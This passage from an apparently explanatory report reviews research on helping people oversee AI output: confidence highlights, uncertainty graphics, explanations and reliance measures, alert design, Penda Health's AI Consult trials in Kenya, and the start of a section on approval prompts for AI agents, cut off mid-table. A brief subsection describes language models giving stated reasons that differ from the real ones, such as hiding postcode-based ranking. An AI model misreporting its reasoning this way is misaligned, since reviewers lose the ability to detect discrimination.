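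Even good highlights can miss an error. In one task, deleting the single highlighted character was enough to pass all the tests but left a bug in an unusual case. Three of the nine programmers with these highlights submitted code with that bug, as did five of the 21 others. These numbers are too small to show that highlights made people neglect the rest of the code, but a reviewer could easily assume that unmarked code is safe.

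Highlighting helped people notice errors in AI search results. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) asked people which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. In the first experiment, people using a search tool built on GPT-3.5 were faster than those using a conventional search engine, but they relied too much on the tool when it was wrong. For one car, it tended to report the cargo space with the seats up instead of down. In a second experiment, some users saw colour-coded highlights based on the AI's confidence. They noticed wrong information much more often and made more accurate decisions.

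Two differences from the coding study may explain this. A car's cargo space has only one correct value, so uncertainty about that figure is more likely to indicate an error than uncertainty about a variable name is. Users can also check a suspicious figure by searching again, without already knowing the answer.

### Graphics for uncertain quantities

When an AI predicts a quantity, such as a house price or an arrival time, a single percentage can't show which values are likely. An *interval* marks a range that should contain, say, 95% of outcomes. A *density plot* is a curve that is higher over more likely values. A *quantile dotplot* replaces the curve with stacked dots that each stand for an equal chance. *Visual Reasoning Strategies for Effect Size Judgments and Decisions* (2020) used 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. *Hypothetical outcome plots* show possible outcomes one after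 another, so that people see how much they vary.

A passenger who accepts a 10% risk of missing her bus can count two dots from the left on a 20-dot plot and plan to be at the stop by the time of the second. If she sees only an interval from 8 to 18 minutes, she knows that arriving within 8 minutes is very safe, but she has to guess how the chances are spread inside the interval to find the time that carries a 10% risk.

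*Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020), a survey of this research, reports that people read probabilities more accurately from quantile dotplots than from density plots. Hypothetical outcome plots tended to reduce laypeople's errors in estimating the size of an effect. The survey also reports that 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely an average is known, can mislead people more than 95% prediction intervals, which show where individual outcomes fall. For example, an AI might estimate that the average hospital stay for a type of patient is between 5.0 and 5.4 days, although individual patients stay from 2 to 11 days. A manager who thought individual stays would last between 5.0 and 5.4 days would be unprepared for many of the longer ones.

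The same survey notes that the graphic people read most accurately may not lead to the best decisions. *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* (2023) offers a way to separate reading accuracy from decision quality, using an experiment in which people decided when to leave for a bus. All the graphics in the experiment gave a perfectly rational reader enough information to choose the best time. Even the average arrival time was enough, because each average went with only one spread of arrival times. If people decide better with one of these graphics than another, it must be because of how they read and use it. Comparing their results with those of a rational reader then shows how much a better design could still improve their decisions.

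Researchers have tried some of these graphics on AI output. *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* used needles and dotplots for predictions on three datasets, one about credit. In a study of house valuation that Kim and colleagues describe, Snehal Prabhudesai and colleagues found that quantile dotplots of an AI's uncertainty made people slow down and think more analytically, so each review also takes longer.

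## Showing explanations, evidence and sources

A low confidence score shows a reviewer which answers to doubt, but she still has to find out whether they are wrong. To help her, designers can show other things next to the answer:

| What the reviewer sees | How developers produce it | What she could check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Measure how much each word or number in the input affects the AI's output | Whether the AI relied on something irrelevant |
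| Heatmap | Do the same for regions of an image and colour the ones that matter most | Whether the AI relied on the right part of the image |
| Written reason | Have a language model or a person write a justification | Whether the facts are true and the argument holds |
| Opposing arguments | Write or highlight a case for two or more answers | Which case is stronger |
| Quotations and links | Search documents for relevant passages | Whether the passage exists and supports the answer |

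LIME is a common method for calculating feature weights. To explain why an AI labelled a hotel review fake, LIME deletes words at random, runs the AI on many of these altered reviews, and fits a simple formula in which each word raises or lowers the probability of "fake". If that probability is 80% with the word "luxury" and 65% without it, "luxury" gets a weight of about 15 points, and the interface highlights it. The highlight shows the person checking the review that the word affected the AI's prediction, but not whether the word is really a sign of a fake review.

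### Explanations compared with confidence scores

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which the previous section mentioned for its results on confidence, also tested explanations. Its 1,626 online participants each did one of three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, or answering logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT). The researchers picked cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. The AI was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set and 65% of the 20 LSAT questions. In pilot studies, people working alone had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT questions.

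Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanation covered either the AI's answer only or its two most likely answers. An "adaptive" version added the second answer only when the AI's confidence was low. For reviews, LIME highlighted words as the explanation, except in one adaptive version, where a researcher picked phrases by hand. For the LSAT, a researcher wrote short arguments with the help of a prep book. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. On the reviews, they also earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't do by copying the AI.

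All the teams scored higher than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Those who also saw an explanation of the AI's answer scored 88%, and no type of explanation significantly improved scores beyond showing confidence.

This small difference is the net result of two opposite effects. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted its answer more often in both cases. Using hand-picked phrases as explanations didn't prevent this. On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw these phrases found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence, but they were not significantly more accurate.

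One exception was book reviews, where explaining the AI's answer raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on books were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less.

The explanations could also add little to the confidence score. In both sets of reviews, seven of the AI's eight errors were in the half with lower confidence, so a participant could find nearly all the errors by reading that half carefully. Few participants seem to have used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. In a sample of written comments, 138 participants mentioned using the explanations, but only 17 mentioned using them for this purpose.

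### Two measures of reliance

Overall accuracy can't show whether an explanation helps people tell good advice from bad or just makes them accept more of it. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore propose two measures. Each participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then makes a final decision. The researchers count only cases in which exactly one of the two was right at first:

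$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{times she switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{times only the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{times she kept her right answer}}{\text{times only she was right}}$$

RAIR stands for relative AI reliance and RSR for relative self-reliance. In the notation of the section on complementarity, RSR is $s$ and RAIR is $1-f$.

In that section's example of 100 scans, the AI was right on 80. Only the AI was right on 15 scans, and only the doctor on 10. Suppose she switches to the AI's answer on 9 of the 15 and keeps her own on 6 of the 10, so RAIR and RSR are both 60%. The team scores $80 + 6 - 6 = 80$. The hospital then adds explanations, and she accepts the AI's answer more often whether or not it is right. She now switches on 12 of the 15 (RAIR 80%) and keeps her answer on 4 of the 10 (RSR 40%), so the team scores $80 + 4 - 3 = 81$. The team is more accurate,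 but she corrects two fewer of the AI's errors. If those errors are missed cancers, the hospital may be worse off.

Schemmer and colleagues used the measures in an experiment with 200 people, who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Everyone saw the AI's answer, and half also saw words highlighted by LIME. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right only half the time.

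| | Answer only | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice (RAIR) | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Kept a correct answer (RSR) | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy before advice | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy after advice | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The data are too imprecise to support the researchers' conclusion that highlights didn't simply make people more accepting. The researchers reason that RSR hardly changed, but their test implies the change could be anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so RSR may have fallen as much as RAIR rose.

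Other experiments also suggest that explanations often make people more likely to accept advice, whether or not it is correct. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to correct advice more often when explanations included examples than when they showed only feature weights. But people who saw examples kept their own correct answers less often than people who saw no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but found no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without.

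A low score on one of these measures doesn't always mean the reviewer made a mistake. If an AI is right 95% of the time and the reviewer has no way to recognise its errors, her best policy is to always follow it, which gives an RSR of zero. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates two kinds of loss. The first comes from following the AI too often or too rarely, and the second from failing to distinguish one case from another. A good explanation should reduce the second. An explanation that only makes people more trusting can at best reduce the first, and a designer could do that more easily by telling them how accurate the AI is.

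### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice. People skip checking the AI's answer when it doesn't seem worth the effort, and an explanation helps if it makes checking much easier than doing the task.

In a simplified version of this argument, $t$ is the cost of doing the task oneself, $v$ the cost of checking the AI's answer with the explanation, $p$ the chance that the AI is wrong, and $B$ the benefit of avoiding an error. Without an explanation, the reviewer does the task herself if $t < pB$ and otherwise accepts the AI's answer. With one, she also has the option of checking, which is worthwhile if $v < pB$. The explanation therefore turns acceptance into checking only if

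$$v < pB < t$$

The researchers tested their theory on 731 online participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. In some conditions, it also drew its path through the maze. When the suggested exit was wrong, the path went through a wall.

| Change | Wrong suggestions accepted |
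|---|---|
| Path added, easy maze (10 × 10 squares) | No clear change |
| Path added, medium maze (25 × 25) | No clear change |
| Path added, hard maze (50 × 50) | Fewer |
| Drawn path instead of written directions, medium and hard mazes | Fewer |
| Bonus of 50 cents per maze instead of 1 cent, hard maze | Fewer |

Most of this fits the inequality. Easy mazes take so little effort ($t$) that people can solve them without the path. Written directions such as "left, up, right" are tedious to follow, so $v$ is high, and they were no better than no explanation. With an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, the larger bonus raises $pB$ from 0.2 cents to 10 cents. The exception is the medium maze, where the researchers predicted a benefit but didn't find one. They suggest the maze wasn't hard enough.

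In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version never accepted a wrong suggestion. But the explanations were designed to make every error visible, whereas a real AI may give a wrong answer with an explanation that looks fine.

### Explanations that allow verification

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the related but stricter claim that explanations help people make better decisions only as far as they let people verify the AI's answer. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, even though filling it in can take half an hour. Showing a path through a maze makes checking easy in the same way. But a judge who learns that an AI gave weight to a defendant's age and past arrests still can't tell whether the defendant will reoffend. Fok and Weld believe that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the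 explanation.

They sorted 29 combinations of a study and a task by whether the explanation allowed verification and whether the team achieved complementarity:

| | Complementarity | Unclear | No complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allows verification | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Doesn't allow it | 0 | 3 | 21 |

The unclear cases include those of Bansal and colleagues, whose teams achieved complementarity with or without explanations.

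The pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fok and Weld themselves judged which explanations allowed verification, and they already knew the results. All five successes also come from maze or question-answering tasks, so something else about those tasks could be responsible.

Both theories can account for why explanations didn't improve accuracy in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. Highlighted words don't prove that a review is positive, and participants took only about 17 seconds per review, so there was little effort to save. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that judging reviews was too easy and that the LSAT explanations were too complicated. However, one can explain almost any failure this way afterwards. To test the theories, researchers would need to measure in advance how long the task and the check take, and then predict which explanations will help.

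Neither theory explains why people accepted more wrong answers when they saw explanations. If an explanation doesn't help people check an answer, they should ignore it and do as well as they would without it. They probably did worse because explanations also persuade. An argument for answer B makes B seem more plausible. Written directions through a maze may have done no harm because a list of turns doesn't make the route seem more plausible.

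Being able to check an answer also isn't enough by itself. In easy mazes, the path still let people check the AI's answer, but it made no difference. A failed check also doesn't always show that the answer is wrong. Fok and Weld point out that when a path crosses a wall, another path may still lead to the same exit. The reviewer then has to solve the maze herself or pass it to someone who can, so the organisation still needs to allow time for that.

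### Heatmaps in medical imaging

One way to make a heatmap of an X-ray is to cover one patch at a time and record how much the AI's probability of disease falls. Other methods use the network's internal values to calculate which regions affected its output most. A heatmap can expose a bad reason for a diagnosis. If an AI reports a collapsed lung and the heatmap highlights a chest drain, the AI may have detected the treatment instead of the disease.

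Researchers can test whether heatmaps locate disease by comparing the coloured region with a radiologist's outline. A common measure is the area covered by both divided by the area covered by either, which is 1 for a perfect match. Radiologists' outlines also differ from one another, so a fair test also scores a second radiologist against the first.

Many heatmaps are much coarser than an expert's outline. Some methods use a late stage of the network, where the whole image may be reduced to a grid of 7 × 7 cells. On an X-ray 35 cm wide, each cell is 5 cm across. If one cell is highlighted around a nodule of 1 cm², the overlap score is only 1/25, or 0.04, although the heatmap marks the right area. Two radiologists whose outlines cover 1.0 and 1.2 cm² and share 0.9 cm² would score about 0.7. A doctor could still use a coarse heatmap to decide where to look, but not to find the nodule's edges.

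A precise heatmap can direct a radiologist to a lump, but it doesn't verify the diagnosis, so she still has to decide whether the lump is malignant. If the AI has missed a tumour, the heatmap may not mark it, and she may look less carefully at the uncoloured areas. Fok and Weld's list includes two studies of heatmaps for image classification, and neither found complementarity. In the MASAI breast-screening trial, radiologists saw marks on suspicious spots together with risk scores, so the trial can't show how much the marks alone help.

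### Reasons and sources from language models

A language model can write a fluent explanation for almost any answer, including a wrong one. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared such explanations with search results by having 80 online workers check factual claims. Some workers read a model's verdict and explanation, while others read passages retrieved by a search engine. Those who read explanations relied on the model too much when its explanation was wrong. The researchers conclude that explanations may not be a reliable replacement for reading the passages, especially when mistakes have serious consequences. In a fact-checking study with ten conditions, described in the section on using AI to check AI output, evidence alone worked best.

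*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the response included clickable sources or when its explanation was inconsistent. Both results fit the idea that people need something they can check. If an explanation gives 1932 as the year a bridge opened and later gives 1937, a reader can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about the bridge. Readers can only catch an error this way if it produces a contradiction, and a model that writes more consistently will produce fewer contradictions even if it is no more accurate. Designers therefore shouldn't remove contradictions just to make answers look tidier.

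Sources can reveal more errors, but only if people read them and the sources are right. In the experiment on hedging in the previous section, participants could open the AI's links, yet they got fewer than half of the questions right when the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge. If the AI only links to a 40-page report, readers have to find the relevant sentence themselves. A designer can make checking easier by showing that sentence next to the claim it supports, with enough context to reveal a misleading quotation.

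In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who used the AI's explanations in their decisions reported relying on the AI more, and those who used the underlying evidence reported relying on it less. These are correlations, so they don't show whether reading evidence makes people more sceptical or sceptical people are more likely to read it.

#### Why a written reason may not be the real one

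When someone asks a language model why it gave an answer, the model writes text that is likely to follow the question. It has learned from human writing what good reasons look like, but its explanation may not describe the calculation that produced the answer. Reasoning that the model writes before answering can influence the answer, but may still leave out something that mattered.

The LSAT experiment is an extreme example. An AI model chose the answers, but a researcher wrote the reasons for them, so the reasons could not describe how the model chose them. The reasons looked to participants as if they came from the AI.

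An explanation may not need to match the model's reasoning to help a person check a single answer. Fok and Weld argue that this faithfulness is largely irrelevant if the explanation lets the person verify the answer. For example, a correct proof is useful even if the AI found the result in some other way.

Whether an explanation gives the AI's actual reasons matters especially when the reviewer wants to know if those reasons were acceptable. Suppose an AI ranks a job applicant low because of her postcode but writes that she has little management experience. The recruiter checks her CV, finds this is true, and approves the ranking. His check confirms the stated fact but doesn't reveal the discrimination. To find out whether the postcode mattered, he could change it, leave everything else the same, and see whether her rank changes.

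## Designing alerts that people act on

An alert tells someone who is busy with something else about a problem they may have missed, whereas confidence scores and explanations help a reviewer who is already looking at a case. The problem can be an error by the AI, a change in a patient's condition or a mistake in the person's own work. An alert's usefulness depends on how the person responds, and people respond less when there are many alerts or most are false, which is called *alert fatigue*.

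### Setting the threshold

An alert combines a detector, which gives each case a score, with a threshold above which the software notifies someone. There are four possible outcomes:

| | Real problem | No problem |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | Hit | False alarm |
| No alert | Miss | Correct silence |

Lowering the alert threshold catches some events that the system would otherwise miss, but it also causes some false alarms. Only a better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once.

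Signal detection theory gives a rule for choosing the threshold. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, the share of cases with a real problem. $C_M$ is the net cost of a miss and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. If $f_1(z)$ and $f_0(z)$ are how common a score $z$ is among cases with and without a problem, the software should raise an alert when

$$\frac{f_1(z)}{f_0(z)} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

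Suppose a faulty AI output causes €500 of harm unless someone checks it, and a check costs €10. Missing a faulty output then costs €490 more than checking it. If 1% of outputs are faulty, the threshold is 99 × 10/490, or about 2, so the software should flag any score that is at least twice as common among faulty outputs as among sound ones. If only 0.1% are faulty, the threshold rises to about 20, because rarer problems require stronger evidence to justify an alert.

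The base rate also determines how many alerts are worth reading. The *positive predictive value* is the share of alerts that point to a real problem. Take a detector that catches 90% of faulty outputs and raises a false alarm on 5% of sound ones, and run it on 10,000 outputs:

| | 1% faulty | 0.1% faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 90 | 9 |
| False alerts | 495 | about 500 |
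| Positive predictive value | 15% | 2% |

In the first column, checking every alert costs €5,850 and prevents €45,000 of harm. In the second, it costs about €5,090 and prevents €4,500, so the alerts are no longer worth having. An organisation could move from the first column to the second if it upgraded to an AI that makes a tenth as many errors but kept the old detector and threshold.

### How people respond to false alarms

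People who have heard many false alarms respond less to the next one, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Many people roughly match their response rate to the reliability of the alerts, so if 15% of alerts are real, they act on about 15%. This is a poor strategy when all the alerts look alike, because checking a random 15% of them finds only 15% of the problems they point to. In the first column above, the reviewer should check every alert, even though most are false.

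The threshold rule assumes that she does. If she instead matches her response rate to the alerts' reliability, a stricter threshold can catch more faults. The next table uses the same detector on 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty:

| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 70 |
| False alerts | 495 | 79 |
| Positive predictive value | 15% | 47% |
| Faults caught if she checks every alert | 90 | 70 |
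| Faults caught if she matches | 14 | 33 |

The lenient threshold costs less with a reviewer who checks everything (about €10,900 in harm and checks, against €16,500 for the strict threshold), but the strict threshold costs less with a reviewer who matches (about €34,300 against €44,000). A designer therefore has to measure how people respond before choosing a threshold, and again afterwards, because the threshold changes how they respond.

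A low response rate can have causes other than alert fatigue. A doctor may dismiss an alert because she has information about the patient that the software lacks. Someone has to review the dismissed alerts to find out whether she was right.

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when an alert appears, from *reliance*, which is not acting when there is no alert. Reliance here has a narrower meaning than reliance on AI in general. False alarms mainly damage compliance, while missed events mainly damage reliance. A nurse whose monitor often sounds for no reason will respond more slowly to the next alarm. If the monitor once stayed silent while a patient got worse, she will start checking on patients herself.

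Relying less on software to flag problems can be good. A strict threshold makes each alert more believable but leaves more problems unflagged, so it is safe only if staff keep looking for problems themselves. Designers should therefore measure both how often people act on alerts and how often they find problems that the software didn't flag.

### Why hospitals have so many alarms

Bedside monitors check patients so often that even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose a ward has 12 patients and the monitors check six measurements on each patient every second. If one check in 10,000 triggers a false alarm, the ward has about 620 false alarms a day, or one every two to three minutes. Designers can require a reading to stay abnormal for several seconds before the alarm sounds. This removes many alarms caused by a patient moving or a loose sensor, but it delays real alarms by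 the same amount.

Drug alerts can be correct but useless. Prescribing software may warn that two drugs interact when the doctor already knows this and has ordered blood tests to watch for it. A hospital that counts such a warning as a true alert will overestimate how useful its alerts are. It should count only the alerts that ought to change what the doctor does.

The sepsis model mentioned in the section on deferral is a weak detector of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had an AUC of 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. If its scores follow bell curves of equal width for patients with and without sepsis, a threshold that catches 80% of sepsis cases would also flag about 65% of the other patients. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 develop sepsis, it would give 40 true alerts and about 610 false ones. Changing the threshold or the display cannot fix this. Even a strong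 detector helps only if its alert comes before doctors have noticed the sepsis and started treatment, so a test should count how many cases it flags before then.

### AI Consult in Kenya

Some of the most detailed evidence on language-model alerts comes from Penda Health, a network of 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the officers' notes for mistakes, and the officers decide whether to accept its corrections.

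*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool whose first version gave advice only when clinicians clicked a button. Clinicians used it in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. Physicians reviewed 1,469 of these consultations and found that in 62% of them, the clinician had changed nothing in response to the advice.

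Clinicians also weren't good at choosing which advice to take. The reviewers judged 115 responses to contain a harmful recommendation, and clinicians fully or partly adopted it in 67 cases (58%). The reviewers saw a risk to the patient in 666 initial notes, and the tool helped reduce or remove it in only 118 (18%). The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because a response could contain many suggestions and removing a risk required the clinician to pick the right one. Follow-up found no patients harmed by the bad advice.

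The second version runs automatically in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. OpenAI, which makes the GPT-4o model behind it, worked with Penda to study it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda randomly gave about half of the 106 clinicians access to the tool. For the others, the software ran the same checks but hid the results, so the researchers could see which alerts these clinicians would have received.

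### Design choices

#### Timing

Penda first considered checking the notes when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the clinician had often already explained the plan to the patient, and changing it was awkward. The final version checks the notes each time the clinician finishes a main field, such as the diagnosis or the medications.

An alert can still come too late if the software is slow or the clinician writes her notes after the visit. Penda's staff found both problems when they watched clinicians at work. They cut the average response time to under three seconds and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. Penda also chose GPT-4o over models that reason for longer, because it judged speed more important than better answers to difficult questions.

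#### Graded urgency and interruption

A red alert is a pop-up that interrupts the clinician. She has to acknowledge it but can leave her decision unchanged. A yellow alert is a ringing bell that she can open or ignore. The green signal is a tick. Early versions had only red pop-ups, so they couldn't raise less serious problems without interrupting. They also had no tick, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming.

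Yellow alerts can matter a great deal. WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Clinical officer Vyonne Njeri thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert, which she could have ignored, advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

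One way to test a graded scale is to check whether errors are more common at the higher levels. The table shows how often independent physicians found an error, depending on the last signal that the software produced in each category (including the hidden ones):

| Category | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Tests | 31% | 33% | 29% |
| Diagnosis | 21% | 35% | 46% |
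| Treatment | 34% | 54% | 68% |

The colours carried information about errors for everything except the choice of tests. Even so, a third of visits with a green signal for treatment had a treatment error, so a clinician who took the tick to mean that her plan was fine would often have been wrong.

Most of the 68% for red treatment alerts, compared with 15% in the earlier example, comes from the base rate. The physicians found treatment errors in just over half of all visits, so a red signal raised the odds of an error from about 1.1 to 2.1, a factor of 1.9. In a clinic where only 1% of visits had a treatment error, an alert that raised the odds by the same factor would be right about 2% of the time. This may understate what the tool can do, because the physicians' ratings were noisy and clinicians had already fixed some of the problems behind red alerts. Still, another hospital can't expect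 the same positive predictive value unless it has a similar error rate.

#### Wording

With each colour, the model gives a reason and an action to consider. "Heart rate is high for his age; listen to the heart" includes both the problem and something the clinician can do about it in a minute. If the alert were "Consider further assessment", she would have to work out both. The first version's full consultation gave several paragraphs on possible diagnoses, tests, gaps in the history and treatments, so she had to find the important point herself.

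People also need to be able to carry out what an alert recommends. Clinicians complained about advice that didn't fit the drugs available locally or Kenyan guidelines, and Penda rewrote its instructions to the model to stop it recommending tests the clinics didn't offer.

#### Repeats and grouping

One problem can set off many alerts. In testing, acknowledging a red alert about an earlier step made the software check the unfinished notes for the current step. That could produce another red alert, which the clinician also had to acknowledge. Penda fixed this by preventing acknowledgements from triggering new checks.

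Even in the tool's final version, clinicians received an average of 7.6 signals per visit, including green ones, and one complained that the tool kept changing its recommended approach. Grouping related alerts could help. If a missing temperature casts doubt on the history, the diagnosis and the prescription, one request to measure it is better than three warnings. But an alert held back to be shown with others may arrive after the clinician has made the decision.

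#### Retiring useless alerts

Penda sets AI Consult's alert thresholds by defining each colour, with examples, in its instructions to the model, rather than by adjusting a number. Missing vital signs trigger a red alert because clinicians need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. The tool also raised red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. These were often reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to take notes very differently, so Penda made that threshold more lenient.

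Clinicians could rate each signal with a thumbs up or down. About 13% of ratings were negative in the first two weeks, falling later to between 4% and 7%. Ratings are a weak guide to which alerts to retire, because clinicians rated only one signal in eight and may not recognise bad advice. Comparing alerts with independent judgements of error is a better guide. By that standard, the alerts about tests are the ones to rewrite or drop, although the estimate for red test alerts is imprecise.

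Penda made most of these changes after watching clinicians and listening to their complaints. It didn't compare versions side by side, so nobody knows how much each change contributed.

### Effects on errors

To measure the tool's effect, 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The first two columns below follow from the published reductions and cover March and April. The last column is for the first month, when clinicians were getting used to the tool:

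| Errors in | Without tool | With tool | Reduction (95% interval) | Reduction in first month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) | 17% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) | 6% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) | 4% |

These are useful improvements, but the physicians still found treatment errors in about half of the visits with the tool. They judged the notes rather than the patients, and the tool prompted clinicians to write fuller notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 without the tool), so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better records of the same care. Agreement between two physicians on whether the same visit contained an error was only fair (0.22 to 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

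Clinicians with the alert tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. The tool prevented one treatment error in about 14 visits, or one for roughly every 48 extra minutes, though it also prevented other kinds of error in that time.

### Getting clinicians to respond

Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red signal still in place, which it called the "left in red" rate. At the start, this rate was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the alerts. Penda's staff reviewed the red alerts and found that most were good, so the problem lay in how clinicians received or used them.

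Penda then made the software faster and more reliable and began a campaign to get clinicians to use it. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained its strengths and limits, managers coached individuals, and each clinician saw how her left-in-red rate compared with her peers'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. Korom and colleagues credit the campaign for much of this, and the larger error reductions after the first month fit that view. But the software improved at about the same time and clinicians had more practice with it, so the study can't separate the effects of the campaign, the better software and the added practice.

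Clinicians can also meet a target like this without improving care. They can clear a red signal by treating the patient differently or by adding a sentence to the notes, and the left-in-red rate improves either way. The independent ratings suggest that care did improve, but an organisation that tracked only the signals couldn't tell. The campaign also worked less well for the clinicians who left the most visits in red, who improved at first and then slipped back.

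Clinicians with the tool also began to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first signal in at least one category was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% for clinicians without the tool. The alerts seem to have taught clinicians what to check. The number of alerts that people act on is therefore a misleading measure of success, because good alerts can reduce the need for later ones.

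Two patients died during the study after the software had raised several red alerts about each of them. One, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, saw a clinician who didn't have the tool and couldn't see the alerts. The other, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, saw a clinician who had the tool. The alerts recommended oxygen and another check of the child's breathing, but this was early in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's reviewers judged that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

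### The later trial

The first study found no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards, but it had follow-up answers for only 39% of visits. In a more rigorous test of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. The trial ran from April to July 2025 and followed 9,347 patients for 14 days, losing contact with only about 1% of enrolled patients. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included return visits for the same symptoms, need for emergency care, missed diagnoses and death.

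Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results probably differ in direction because patients in the two groups came from different mixes of clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for example, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. WEMU reported the adjusted figure as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, which makes the tool look better than the data justify.

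The trial was too small to settle the question. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%, a large effect to expect from a tool that had cut diagnosis and treatment errors by about 15%. According to Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians did find better diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians with the tool, consistent with the earlier study. The median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups, so the large increase in time did not recur.

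The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that 716 of the 1,000 decisions were unjustified. Even if those included all 195 cases in which clinicians followed the advice fully, the panel would still have considered at least 521 of the 805 departures from it unjustified.

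Most of these clinicians, then, were not dismissing bad alerts. But the panel worked from records, while the clinicians saw the patients and may have known that a patient couldn't afford a test or had already refused it. Asking clinicians for a short reason when they leave a red alert unresolved would help to separate these cases from neglect, though it would add a click. Because the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool, it is a better guide than the first study to what happens when an organisation simply turns on such a tool.

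## Overseeing AI agents through approval prompts, summaries and activity records

An AI agent may need a person's approval before it deletes a file or pays for something. Unlike most alerts, an approval prompt pauses the work until someone answers, and an agent may send hundreds of these prompts in one session.

### Where a person can step in

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research that does tasks in a web browser. Suppose a woman asks such an agent to buy museum tickets for Saturday. She has several chances to see or stop what it does:

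| Stage | What she can do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
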